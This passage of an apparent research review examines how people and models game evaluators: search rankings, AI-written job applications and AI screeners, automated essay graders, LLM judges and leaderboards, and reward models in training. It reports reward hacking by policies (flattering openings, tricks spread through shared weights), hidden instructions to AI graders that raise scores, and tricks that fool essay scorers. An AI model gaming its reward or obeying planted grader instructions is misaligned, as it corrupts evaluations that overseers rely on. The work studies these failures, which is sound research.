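The other reading is that each revision mainly moved gaming to subtler signals. Site owners went from manipulating words to manipulating links, then to borrowing other sites' reputations and writing articles for AI assistants. The rewards also grew as more people relied on search, which made it worth spending more on gaming. Language models have since made fluent, relevant text much cheaper to produce, so a signal that was expensive to fake when a search engine adopted it may no longer be. Where high costs do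 drive out amateurs, they can leave gaming to professional agencies and their richest clients, which widens the differences in gaming ability.

The evidence best fits a mixture of gaming being reduced and gaming moving elsewhere. Individual tricks clearly lose value, and people clearly find replacements, but nobody has measured whether the replacements add up to as much gaming as before. The studies count affiliate links, spam sites or paid articles, and each of these can fall while total gaming stays the same.

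Product searches would be a good place to measure the total amount of gaming, because consumer organisations test many products in laboratories. Researchers could check whether the products recommended by the top results did well in those tests, before and after each update. The recommendations would agree better with the tests if gaming had fallen, but no better if it had only moved, even though the features of the top pages had changed. Researchers could also track what search optimisation agencies charge. If an update makes gaming harder, agencies should have to charge more for the same position, whereas if gaming only moves, clients would spend about as much as before on a different service. Google could release an update in some countries before others, so that researchers could separate its effect from other changes on the web.

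Outsiders may find such data harder to collect than Bevendorff and colleagues did. Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026. Since September, it has also been showing altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings, according to trade press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026). One tracking company found altered results on 8% of its pages, and another estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the tracker. Researchers who collect results automatically would first have to check that Google is showing them the same results as everyone else.

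## Hiring tools that read the whole application

Search engines kept changing their rules as site owners adapted. In hiring, applicants' tools have recently changed faster than employers' methods, so researchers could observe how employers respond when a signal they rely on suddenly becomes easy to produce.

What an applicant can fake depends on how the employer screens. A keyword filter only checks for certain terms, which applicants can copy from the job advert. A recruiter or language model that reads the whole application also looks for signs that the applicant understands the particular job. Until recently, applicants had to spend time tailoring each application to show this, but an AI model can now write a tailored letter in seconds. An interview with a person or an AI voice agent requires answers on the spot, which are harder to leave to a machine. Applicants can still rehearse, exaggerate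 and choose which traits to show. If they record their answers alone, without follow-up questions, they may also be able to read from a script.

### A writing tool on Freelancer.com

On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, a platform where employers hire people for short online jobs, introduced a button that writes a cover letter tailored to the job description. Only workers on certain paid memberships could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzes more than 5 million cover letters sent between January and September 2023 for web programming and internet marketing jobs. The average job attracted about 51 applications.

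They measured tailoring by how much a letter's words overlapped with those in the job description, giving more weight to unusual words. This measure is close to what a keyword filter counts, and it ignores style. Before the tool existed, employers seemed to treat tailoring as a sign of something they wanted. Among applicants for the same job, those whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were 17% more likely to be hired.

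About 65% of the workers with access tried the tool, and it wrote about 17% of all letters after its launch. Workers sent over three-quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking the tool's button. The researchers estimated the tool's effect by comparing how letters changed among workers with and without access. They revised the paper in November 2026, using a slightly larger sample and a different measure of reputation. In the table, a "link" is the extra chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) or an offer associated with a given increase in tailoring or reputation.

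| Change after the launch | September 2025 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring, if the worker used the tool | +1.36 standard deviations | +1.31 standard deviations |
| Link between tailoring and callbacks | −51% | −52% |
| Link between tailoring and offers | −79% | about −100% |
| Link between reputation and callbacks | +5% | +22% |

The reputation figures differ so much because the earlier one uses a worker's rank among the applicants for a job, while the later one uses the platform's score for past work. In both versions, employers gave more attention to reputation when choosing whom to contact, but not when making the final offer.

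Employers also discounted letters written without the tool. In the 2026 version, Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, though some of those workers may have used ChatGPT. The change came within the first month and was larger among employers who had already hired someone on the platform (51%) than among those who had not (29%).

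The 2025 version includes a simple model of why this happens. The quality of a letter, h, is the worker's ability plus some noise, plus a fixed boost A if the worker has the tool. Let μ be average ability and k the share of the original variation in letters that reflects ability. Before the tool, an employer's best estimate of ability is

μ + k(h − μ).

After the launch it is

μ + k(h − μ − A·g(h)),

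where g(h) is the probability that someone with the tool wrote a letter of that quality. Better letters are more likely to come from the tool, so they earn a larger discount, and estimated ability rises more slowly with quality.

In this model, information is lost only because the employer doesn't know who used the tool. If everyone used it and gained the same boost, the employer could subtract A and lose nothing, as in Ball's model of equal distortion. When the boost is 1.3 standard deviations and the tool writes 17% of letters, the average link between letters and ability weakens by only about a fifth in the model. The link between letters and callbacks actually fell by half. One likely reason is that workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained the most, which made good and bad writers look more alike. Other AI tools may have contributed, and employers may have discounted letters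 more than they needed to.

The tool's benefit to its users is uncertain. Access raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

In this market, employers responded to gaming by giving less weight to a feature that had become easy to fake and more to past reviews, which were still hard to fake. The earlier formula for inflation, w²/c, implies the same response. When a feature becomes easier to fake, c falls, and the evaluator should reduce the weight w. But newcomers have no past reviews, so they may find it harder to get their first job. The data also cover only the five months after the launch, on a platform where employers can easily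 see past reviews. Employers hiring school leavers, or colleges choosing students, may have nothing comparable to rely on.

### How much reputation can replace

A signal that is hard to fake helps only if it also predicts quality. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same platform and reached a less reassuring conclusion. They had an LLM grade each application on nine criteria. Five of these measured how well the application addressed the particular job. Those five counted double, but they scored zero if the worker had copied nearly all the text from another application.

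Before LLMs, an application one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. In applications sent after March 2024, the same improvement was worth $15, while the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation rose from $28 to $46. Before LLMs, workers who spent longer on an application also tended to write a better one, and better applications predicted successful work. Among applications written with the platform's tool, those that took longer tended to get lower grades, and grades no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

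Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the pre-LLM market, in which able workers find it easier to write a good application, and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from the writing. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and the share of jobs filled fell by 1.5%. Employers as a group gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than offset the lower ability of the workers they hired.

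Two estimates explain most of this result. Reputation and the other characteristics that employers can see account for only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Able workers also tend to have higher costs, so they do worse when applicants can compete only on price.

The simulation shows how hiring could get worse even if employers fill about as many jobs as before. It assumes that applications provide no information and that employers find no new signals, but employers still valued a good application somewhat in 2024, and Cui and colleagues saw no fall in completed projects. The model's measure of ability is also inferred from workers' bids and effort, not observed directly. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the simulated one, but reputation seems unlikely to replace all the information that letters used to provide.

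### When AI help makes applications more informative

AI help doesn't have to make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that its effect depends on who benefits most from it. In their model, an application's quality is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. The reader's average squared error in judging expertise is

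(1 − ρ²) × the variance of expertise,

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the application.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, ρ² is 0.5 and the average error is 0.5. Now add an AI boost with a variance of 0.25. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise and raises the error to 0.56. If novices gain more than experts, with a covariance of −0.25, the error rises to 0.68. But if experts gain more, with a covariance of +0.25, the error falls to 0.43, because AI help makes experts easier to recognise.

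To test this, the researchers had 343 people write job applications or start-up pitches in 2023, some in a field where they had experience and some in a field where they had none. Each person first wrote without ChatGPT, then could use it to rewrite the text. Another 801 people with experience hiring or investing in the field estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew whether the writer could have used ChatGPT.

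Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Average squared error, the simplest measure, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. They rated experts slightly higher, but their error would have been lower, at 0.25, if they had put the chance that a writer was an expert at 50% every time. Their average estimate was 45% with or without ChatGPT, but with it they were less sure who the experts were and were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check.

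ChatGPT helped novices more than experts among writers from English-speaking countries, but it helped experts more among writers from other countries, perhaps because those experts knew the field's English terms and could give it better instructions. For writers from other countries, screening became more accurate on one of the two main measures.

Careful readers may also ignore much of what AI improves. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 137 students in the Netherlands wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four companies, who didn't know there were two groups, rated the letters from students with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker writers gained the most. Yet the recruiters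 were no more likely to want to interview the students with ChatGPT.

The recruiters cared mainly about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved generic parts of the letter, such as the introduction and conclusion, but not the part about motivation, although students repeatedly asked it for help there. It reduced grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, and the recruiters found the letters no clearer overall. The polish raised the letter's mark without changing the decision, which supports reading applications in context. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest change in interview chances, and the students used GPT-3.5. A newer model might write about motivation more convincingly.

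In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying which ones involved AI. When the researchers told them which ones did, they gave higher ratings to the best letters written without AI and were more likely to invite those writers to an interview. Recruiters can therefore reward individual effort only if someone tells them which letters were written without AI. Otherwise they have to discount every good letter, as employers on Freelancer.com did.

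### When a language model reads the application

Human employers learned to discount polished text, but a language model may reward it. Xu and colleagues found that a screening LLM favored résumés it had written itself, in an experiment that kept the facts the same. In each simulated round, the LLM saw five candidates, each with one summary written by a person and one written by the LLM.

Both summaries described the same candidate, so this advantage came entirely from gaming. Such gaming also takes little effort if the applicant can guess which model the employer uses. An employer that replaces its recruiters with an LLM may therefore increase the reward for polish again, after human readers had reduced it.

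Applicants also change how they present themselves when they know that AI will assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) point out in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that new laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI make this more common. They ran 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, which they describe in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*. When people believed AI was judging them, they emphasised their analytical traits and played down empathy, creativity and intuition. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that machines are purely rational and lack emotional intelligence, according to PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026).

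These applicants are responding to a guess about the scoring rule, like the people in Nairobi who faced a hidden rule. If they try to appear analytical but the AI system looks for empathy, as it might for a nursing job, they may lower their own scores, and the employer still gets a distorted picture of them. If the guess is right, the employer may end up choosing people who are good at appearing analytical.

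AI assessment may also discourage people from applying. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants wrote an application and then decided whether to submit it. Application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men when ChatGPT alone would judge the application than when a person would. Combining human and AI judgement also deterred some people. Women who disliked competition applied least often, even though ChatGPT gave their applications the highest marks of any group. An employer that compares applicants before and after introducing an AI screener could therefore mistake a change in who applies for a change in how much applicants game the process.

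### Interviews led by AI

The largest field experiment on AI interviews produced more encouraging results. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test.

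With the AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results.

If the AI interview had been easier to bluff through, the extra hires should have been worse workers or left sooner. But retention rose by about as much as job starts, so people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as other new workers. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in productivity. The transcripts suggest that the interviews worked because the AI agent followed a more consistent structure than human interviewers while still adapting to each applicant. This approach was associated with more job-relevant information.

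This is fairly good evidence that a richer evaluator can learn more without allowing more gaming, but the conditions were favourable. A spoken interview is close to the actual work of a customer service agent, so doing well in it already demonstrates part of the skill. Applicants had also had little opportunity to learn what the new interview rewarded, and 30 days is a short time in which to judge a hire. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports practical drawbacks too, with technical faults disrupting about 7% of the AI interviews and recruiters taking about twice as long to review the notes.

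Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Jabarian and another economist, Pëllumb Reshidi, used data from the experiment to model what employers can infer from such a choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that applicants choose strategically, picking the interviewer they think will make them look stronger. An employer that ignores this hires more people, including more who don't suit the job. If it takes the choice into account, it makes better decisions, but weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment.

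### Paying to show interest

A tailored letter used to show interest because it took time to write. Some platforms now try to restore that information by putting a price on a different signal. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes a signal that was free, the weekly hours workers said they had available on online job platforms. It helped employers at first, but eventually 88.6% of workers claimed to be available for at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were. Workers who claimed full-time availability accepted invitations hardly more often than those who claimed limited availability.

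Researchers then tested an "Available Now" badge that cost workers about $0.30 a week and did not affect their position in search results. The ten-week experiment included 84,425 employers and 243,126 workers, and only a random group of employers could see the badge. Those employers signed about 2.6% more contracts than the others. Nearly 40% of active workers rented the badge. Even before the experiment, these workers had received more invitations than other active workers and accepted a larger share of them.

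Even such a small price can separate available workers from those with no free time, who gain little from invitations they would have to refuse. Two years later, when every employer could see the badge, workers who rented it received about 50% more invitations than those who didn't. Stronger workers were more likely to rent the badge, so this difference doesn't show how many invitations it caused, but it suggests that the badge had not become meaningless like the free indicator.

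In another experiment, workers could bid platform coins for one of three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants. Paying for a place raised the chance of being hired by 40.8%. About four-fifths of this increase came from the position itself, and the remaining fifth, or about 8 percentage points, came from the label telling employers that the worker had paid. Workers were therefore mostly buying attention, not a way to prove their interest. Still, the workers who paid were stronger candidates on average, and employers who saw the label were more likely to hire the same person again later. The researchers think unsuitable workers rarely paid because they would still have to compete with better candidates at the interview.

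A higher price might make the signal more convincing, but it would also favour applicants with more money. Limiting how many signals each applicant can send avoids this. The recruitment software company Greenhouse has tested a "dream job" flag that each applicant can use only a few times. An applicant can have a language model write a hundred enthusiastic letters but cannot attach a flag to all of them.

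## Language models as graders of essays, papers and rival models

Employers on Freelancer.com could look at past reviews once cover letters had lost much of their value, but an exam grader usually has only the text. Testing companies have scored essays by computer for decades, at first by counting features and more recently with LLMs that assess the whole answer. LLMs now also grade research papers and other AI models. All these graders score finished work, but *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models do much the same job during training.

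### What early essay graders counted

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities a teacher cares about from the countable features that tend to accompany them. For example, a computer that could not judge whether a word was apt could still count how many of an essay's words were not on a list of common ones. Perelman argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the field never moved far beyond this idea.

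Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with a small, fixed set of features. According to Perelman, it scores vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation and development by the number and average length of the essay's parts. ETS fits the features' weights to scores from human readers. Long words and long paragraphs predict good essays but don't make an essay good, and a student can easily add them.

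### Experts try to fool e-rater

ETS tested this weakness itself in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). The researchers told 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and writing specialists, how the program worked and which cue words it looked for. The participants wrote some essays they expected e-rater to overrate and others they expected it to underrate. Two trained readers also scored all 63 essays.

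The writers were right about 26 of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to overrate. It scored eight of those at least two points higher than the readers did, on a six-point scale. The writers were right about only 10 of the 24 essays they expected it to underrate, so it was much easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked best. Rambling or illogical essays also scored well if they used relevant words and complex sentences.

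The two readers' scores for these essays correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's scores correlated with either reader's at only about 0.4. On ordinary GRE essays, later versions of e-rater agreed with a human reader about as well as a second reader did, so a test on ordinary essays would not have revealed the problem.

### After ETS blocked repetition

ETS responded with a correction, and e-rater's later history is a small test of whether gaming moved elsewhere. Newer versions flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters, according to a summary of *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

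In 2014 Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's online GRE practice service, and 16 received the top score of 6. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long. Longer essays still scored higher, as long as the writer didn't repeat the same words.

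ETS then developed a flag for BABEL essays, but it only marks them as suspicious, and their scores remained moderate to high. As Perelman reads ETS's own data, the updated e-rater gave them mostly 3s and 4s on the two GRE tasks, and almost entirely 5s on a task that was probably from an English-language test.

Students can't run the BABEL Generator in an exam hall, so these scores show that a weakness exists but not how often people exploit it. Better evidence about real test-takers comes from one GRE task, where ETS researchers found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human readers did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which a human reader would recognise as slightly off topic.

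If that explanation is right, gaming moved from copied paragraphs to memorised ones. It probably also shrank, because memorising several hundred words of adaptable prose takes far more effort than pasting a paragraph twice, and because ETS has human readers score GRE essays too.

### Old tricks against newer graders

Two recent studies tried similar tricks on more capable graders. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on about 15,500 school essays with human scores from 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a GPT-5-based grader that scores short answers about teamwork and similar skills from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change in score.

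| Change to the answer | DeBERTa grader | GPT-5 grader |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer once | +0.93 | −0.29 |
| Repeat it twice | +1.28 | not tested |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 | not tested |
| Add a paragraph of impressive nonsense | −0.05 | not tested |
| Restate the scenario | not tested | +0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | not tested | +0.17 |
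| Swap in an answer to another question on the same skill | not tested | −0.73 |
| Swap in an answer about a different skill | not tested | −1.42 |

The DeBERTa grader reads words in context, and it gave no credit for vocabulary that didn't fit the essay. But repeating the essay, the crudest trick from 2001, still worked. Nearly 80% of essays gained at least a point when repeated once. On ordinary essays, the grader agreed closely with human readers, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It had probably learned that longer essays tend to be better, because its training essays rarely repeated themselves.

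The GPT-5 grader penalised repetition. Its LLM only identifies particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a simple regression converts these into a score. That design may matter as much as the newer model. The two tests also measure different things. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs their test.

Even this grader can reward memorised answers. The original answers averaged 3.11, or 2.11 points above the minimum, and they kept about 65% of those 2.11 points when moved to a different question about the same skill. A student who memorised one good answer about collaboration could therefore expect some credit for it on other collaboration questions. The stock phrase added little to scores, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one phrase and did not test combinations.

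Other LLM graders vary widely, and some barely check whether an answer fits the question. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports a test in which researchers altered or replaced the questions but kept the answers. GPT-4.1-nano's average rating fell from 66 to 26, as it should have, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 62 to 58. The claim that LLM graders resist gaming is therefore too broad.

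### What sways an LLM judge

Developers mostly use LLM judges for pairwise comparison. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that receives a question and two answers, may write an explanation, and then names the better answer. Some judges favour an answer because it comes first or second, so careful testers run each comparison in both orders. The paper also lists known preferences for longer answers, certain styles and the judge's own writing.

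The size of these effects depends on the judge and the task. Length alone added almost a point with the DeBERTa grader and nothing with the GPT-5 grader. Walsh and Ivan also had an LLM rewrite answers in simpler or more complex language while keeping the meaning. The simplest versions scored 2.89 on average and the most complex 3.22, a small advantage for complex language on a test that isn't meant to reward writing style.

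*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing. Style made little difference in mathematics, where the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Polish thus seems to raise grades most where a grader has no right answer to check against.

The grader in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) rejected over 90% of fake answers, including ones that simply claimed to be good, but it occasionally gave such claims partial credit. When given only the word "solution", it sometimes worked out a correct justification from the reference material and credited that to the student. People can also include instructions to an AI reviewer in the text, sometimes hidden from human readers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found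 that such instructions can raise scores.

An LLM grader may give LLM-written essays high marks because they meet the criteria better, not because it favours its own kind of writing. Human readers can favour such essays too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 6 student essays and 24 LLM essays on a 100-point scale. The LLM essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and 45% of that gap came from correct spelling and a suitable register. The student essays did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. The résumé experiment by Xu, Li and Jiang is better evidence of self-preference, because it kept the facts about each candidate the same.

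### Criteria that rise and fall together

Splitting a verdict into criteria should show what drove it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with a baseline model's. They had four LLM judges rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then tried to predict the verdicts from the five ratings.

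The ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and for DeepSeek-R1-32B about 90% without its reasoning step and 71% with it. Some of this variation could come from sensible changes of weight, since the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question. All four judges are also old models by now.

Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Good answers are often both correct and complete, but correlations this high suggest that a judge's overall preference for an answer raises its score on every criterion. If so, dropping the style rating from a leaderboard won't remove the influence of style, because style also affects the correctness rating.

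Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, found something similar inside 25 small language models. They took good English exam answers, made versions that were worse in one quality, such as grammar or vocabulary, and recorded how each change altered the model's internal activity. They then artificially reversed these changes in activity while the model scored a damaged answer. Reversing the "vocabulary" change raised the score of an answer with bad grammar almost as much as reversing the "grammar" change did. The advantage of the matching correction was only about 2% of the effect. These models weren't trained to follow instructions, so commercial graders may separate the criteria better. Where a grader doesn't separate them, a candidate can make up for a weakness with whichever quality is easiest to improve.

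Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into a ranking with a method similar to chess ratings. After this step, the ratings on the five criteria explain almost all the remaining variation, so the ranking looks far more orderly than the verdicts behind it. Averaging over many questions removes random noise, but it does not remove a consistent preference for one model.

### Correcting a leaderboard for length

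A leaderboard can estimate how much its judge favors longer answers and correct for it. In an invented example, when two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model whose answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's wins 65% of comparisons, or odds of about 1.86 to 1. Dividing by 1.5 to remove the effect of length leaves odds of about 1.24 to 1, which is a corrected win rate of about 55%.

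The correction removes the reward for padding, so a developer who had relied on padding would drop in the ranking. But if the developer then replaces the 200 extra words with headings and bold type that also multiply the odds of winning by 1.5, the model wins 65% of the time again. The whole gain now comes from formatting, which the correction doesn't adjust for. The leaderboard could correct for formatting too, but only for features that someone has thought to measure.

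Correcting for length can also take deserved credit away from answers that are longer because they contain more. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) finds that LLM essay scores fall in too narrow a range, which misjudges the strongest and weakest writers. It warns that adjusting those scores by essay length can reward verbosity.

A leaderboard would need human experts to compare answers from before and after a correction to tell whether it reduced gaming, because a second LLM may share the judge's blind spots. Gehrmann asked several models whether a summary's claims could be traced to the original article. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. But both models matched the human labels less well than an older model trained for the task.

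### Submitting many versions

Developers can also raise a score without changing any model if a leaderboard lets them test several versions privately and publish only the best, because the top score is partly luck. On 500 questions, a model that truly wins half its comparisons will typically score about 2.2 percentage points above or below 50%. If chance affected each version independently, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 3.4 points too high on average. The real gain would be smaller, since the versions answer the same questions and resemble one another.

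A longer test reduces this luck but not the effect of style. If the versions differ in tone or layout, the winner tends to be the one whose style raises the judge's score most, even if the developer doesn't know what that style is. Correcting for length would only shift the selection towards other features.

### Training for the expected test

A developer can also make real progress on a benchmark at the expense of everything the benchmark leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and publishes a test of those. The developer may know about other important tasks but gets no reward for doing well on them.

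They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society if it omits some of the tasks that matter. An omitted task may be important enough to make a different model the better choice, and the published score gives the developer no reason to build that model.

In one simulation, a model has a limited capacity to divide among skills, so the squares of its skill levels can add up to at most 1. With eight equally important skills, a balanced model has a level of about 0.35 in each, for a total of 2.83. If the published test covers only four of them, the developer gets the highest test score with a level of 0.5 in those four and zero in the rest. This raises each tested skill by 41% but lowers the total to 2.

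This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, who drills pupils for the test and neglects their writing. Performance on the tested tasks does improve, but overall quality falls as the score rises, so the gap G grows. A broader benchmark helps to the extent it covers the missing skills, but evaluators add tasks slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. To address this, they propose drawing the test tasks at random.

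The evidence is a proof and a simulation based on the results of 48 models, and neither measures how much developers actually specialise. The assumption of fixed capacity may also exaggerate the trade-off, since training on one task can improve a model's performance on others.

### Judges that age

A judge can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. Singh and colleagues trained judges on older models' answers to difficult maths problems, then tested them on answers from newer models. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the correct verdict was always clear.

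In all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods, the judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older models' answers. Retraining the judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Judges did worse when the answers they assessed differed from those they had learned from. Newer answers were not simply harder to judge, since in eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older ones. Unfamiliar questions also lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points.

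The newer models were not trained against these judges, so the decline in accuracy is not gaming. But it makes gaming harder to measure. If a judge becomes less reliable with each generation of models, readers of its leaderboard might mistake errors caused by the judge's age for gaming by developers. Comparing the judge's accuracy on models whose developers never had access to it would help to distinguish the two causes.

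Retraining the judges can also change the standing of models already on the leaderboard. On the older models' answers, the accuracy of judges trained from scratch on newer answers ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the judges they replaced. Singh and colleagues also continued training the old judges on newer answers. For two of the three models, this worked about as well on newer answers as training from scratch.

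## What changes when the scored party is a model in training

When a developer uses a grader in training, each score changes what the model writes next.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical training loop. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote eight responses, and an LLM judge scored each from 0 to 9. The training program subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. It then made above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how much each step could change the model. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps.

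Suppose the eight responses score 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 8. The average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the highest-scoring response gets +2.33 and the two lowest-scoring get −1 each. If the highest-scoring response got its 8 because it opened by praising the user's question, the policy becomes more likely to open with praise. The training loop doesn't check why a response scored well, so gaming can emerge without intent to deceive.

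Gaming can appear even when the model doesn't change. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried this on a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, the reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a larger reference model fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 responses, the reward model picked a pothole, which the reference model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the reference model made mistakes too.

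A better evaluator can remove a crude trick in training, as it can in hiring. Early reward models for text counted the words a response shared with a reference text, and policies produced disjointed text full of the right words. Gehrmann reports that scores based on meaning greatly reduced this problem, but does not measure what other gaming took its place.

### A policy compared with a job applicant

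An applicant might send a few dozen applications, whereas a training run like that of Liu and colleagues scores more than a million responses. A trick that appears once in 100,000 responses would still earn a reward about a dozen times. Gaming is therefore more likely to move elsewhere, because after a developer blocks one trick, the model has enough attempts to find another.

A model in training also gets more feedback than people usually do. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and the people in Nairobi who faced a hidden rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. A policy gets a score for every response. Liu and colleagues made this score more precise by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so even a small shift in those probabilities changed the result. Keeping the judge's rules secret therefore gives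 little protection against a policy that can learn from its scores.

A policy can also write nonsense as easily as sense, without the wasted time and risk of embarrassment that would discourage a human applicant from sending a nonsensical letter. It can therefore use tricks that few people would try, which is another reason to expect gaming to move elsewhere rather than decrease. However, training can only reward responses that the policy actually produces.

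The lack of variety among a policy's responses makes a trick easier to notice but can also let tricks accumulate. Hidden text appeared in about 1% of résumés, whereas a successful trick can spread to nearly all of a policy's responses, so a developer who reads them will easily notice it and can more easily reduce it. But once all eight responses in a group contain the trick, subtracting the group's average score cancels its effect. The trick stays, and the remaining differences between responses determine which ones score highest, so training can then add a second trick.

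Applicants pass on tricks through friends and paid advisers, but a model uses the same weights for every response, so a trick that earns a reward on one prompt can spread to others at once. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found in *Wrong the Same Way* that sharing weights can also suppress tricks. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong.

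Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but the share ended at 16.0% on average when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. Training on a problem where a wrong answer works raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on a problem where it fails lowers it. When each problem had its own weights, the number of problems on which a wrong answer worked made almost no difference.

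The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting share. With training steps three times as large, the share rose in all ten, by an average of 60 percentage points. Whether the share rises or falls therefore depends on the training settings, but widely effective tricks consistently did better than narrow ones, except where training broke down.

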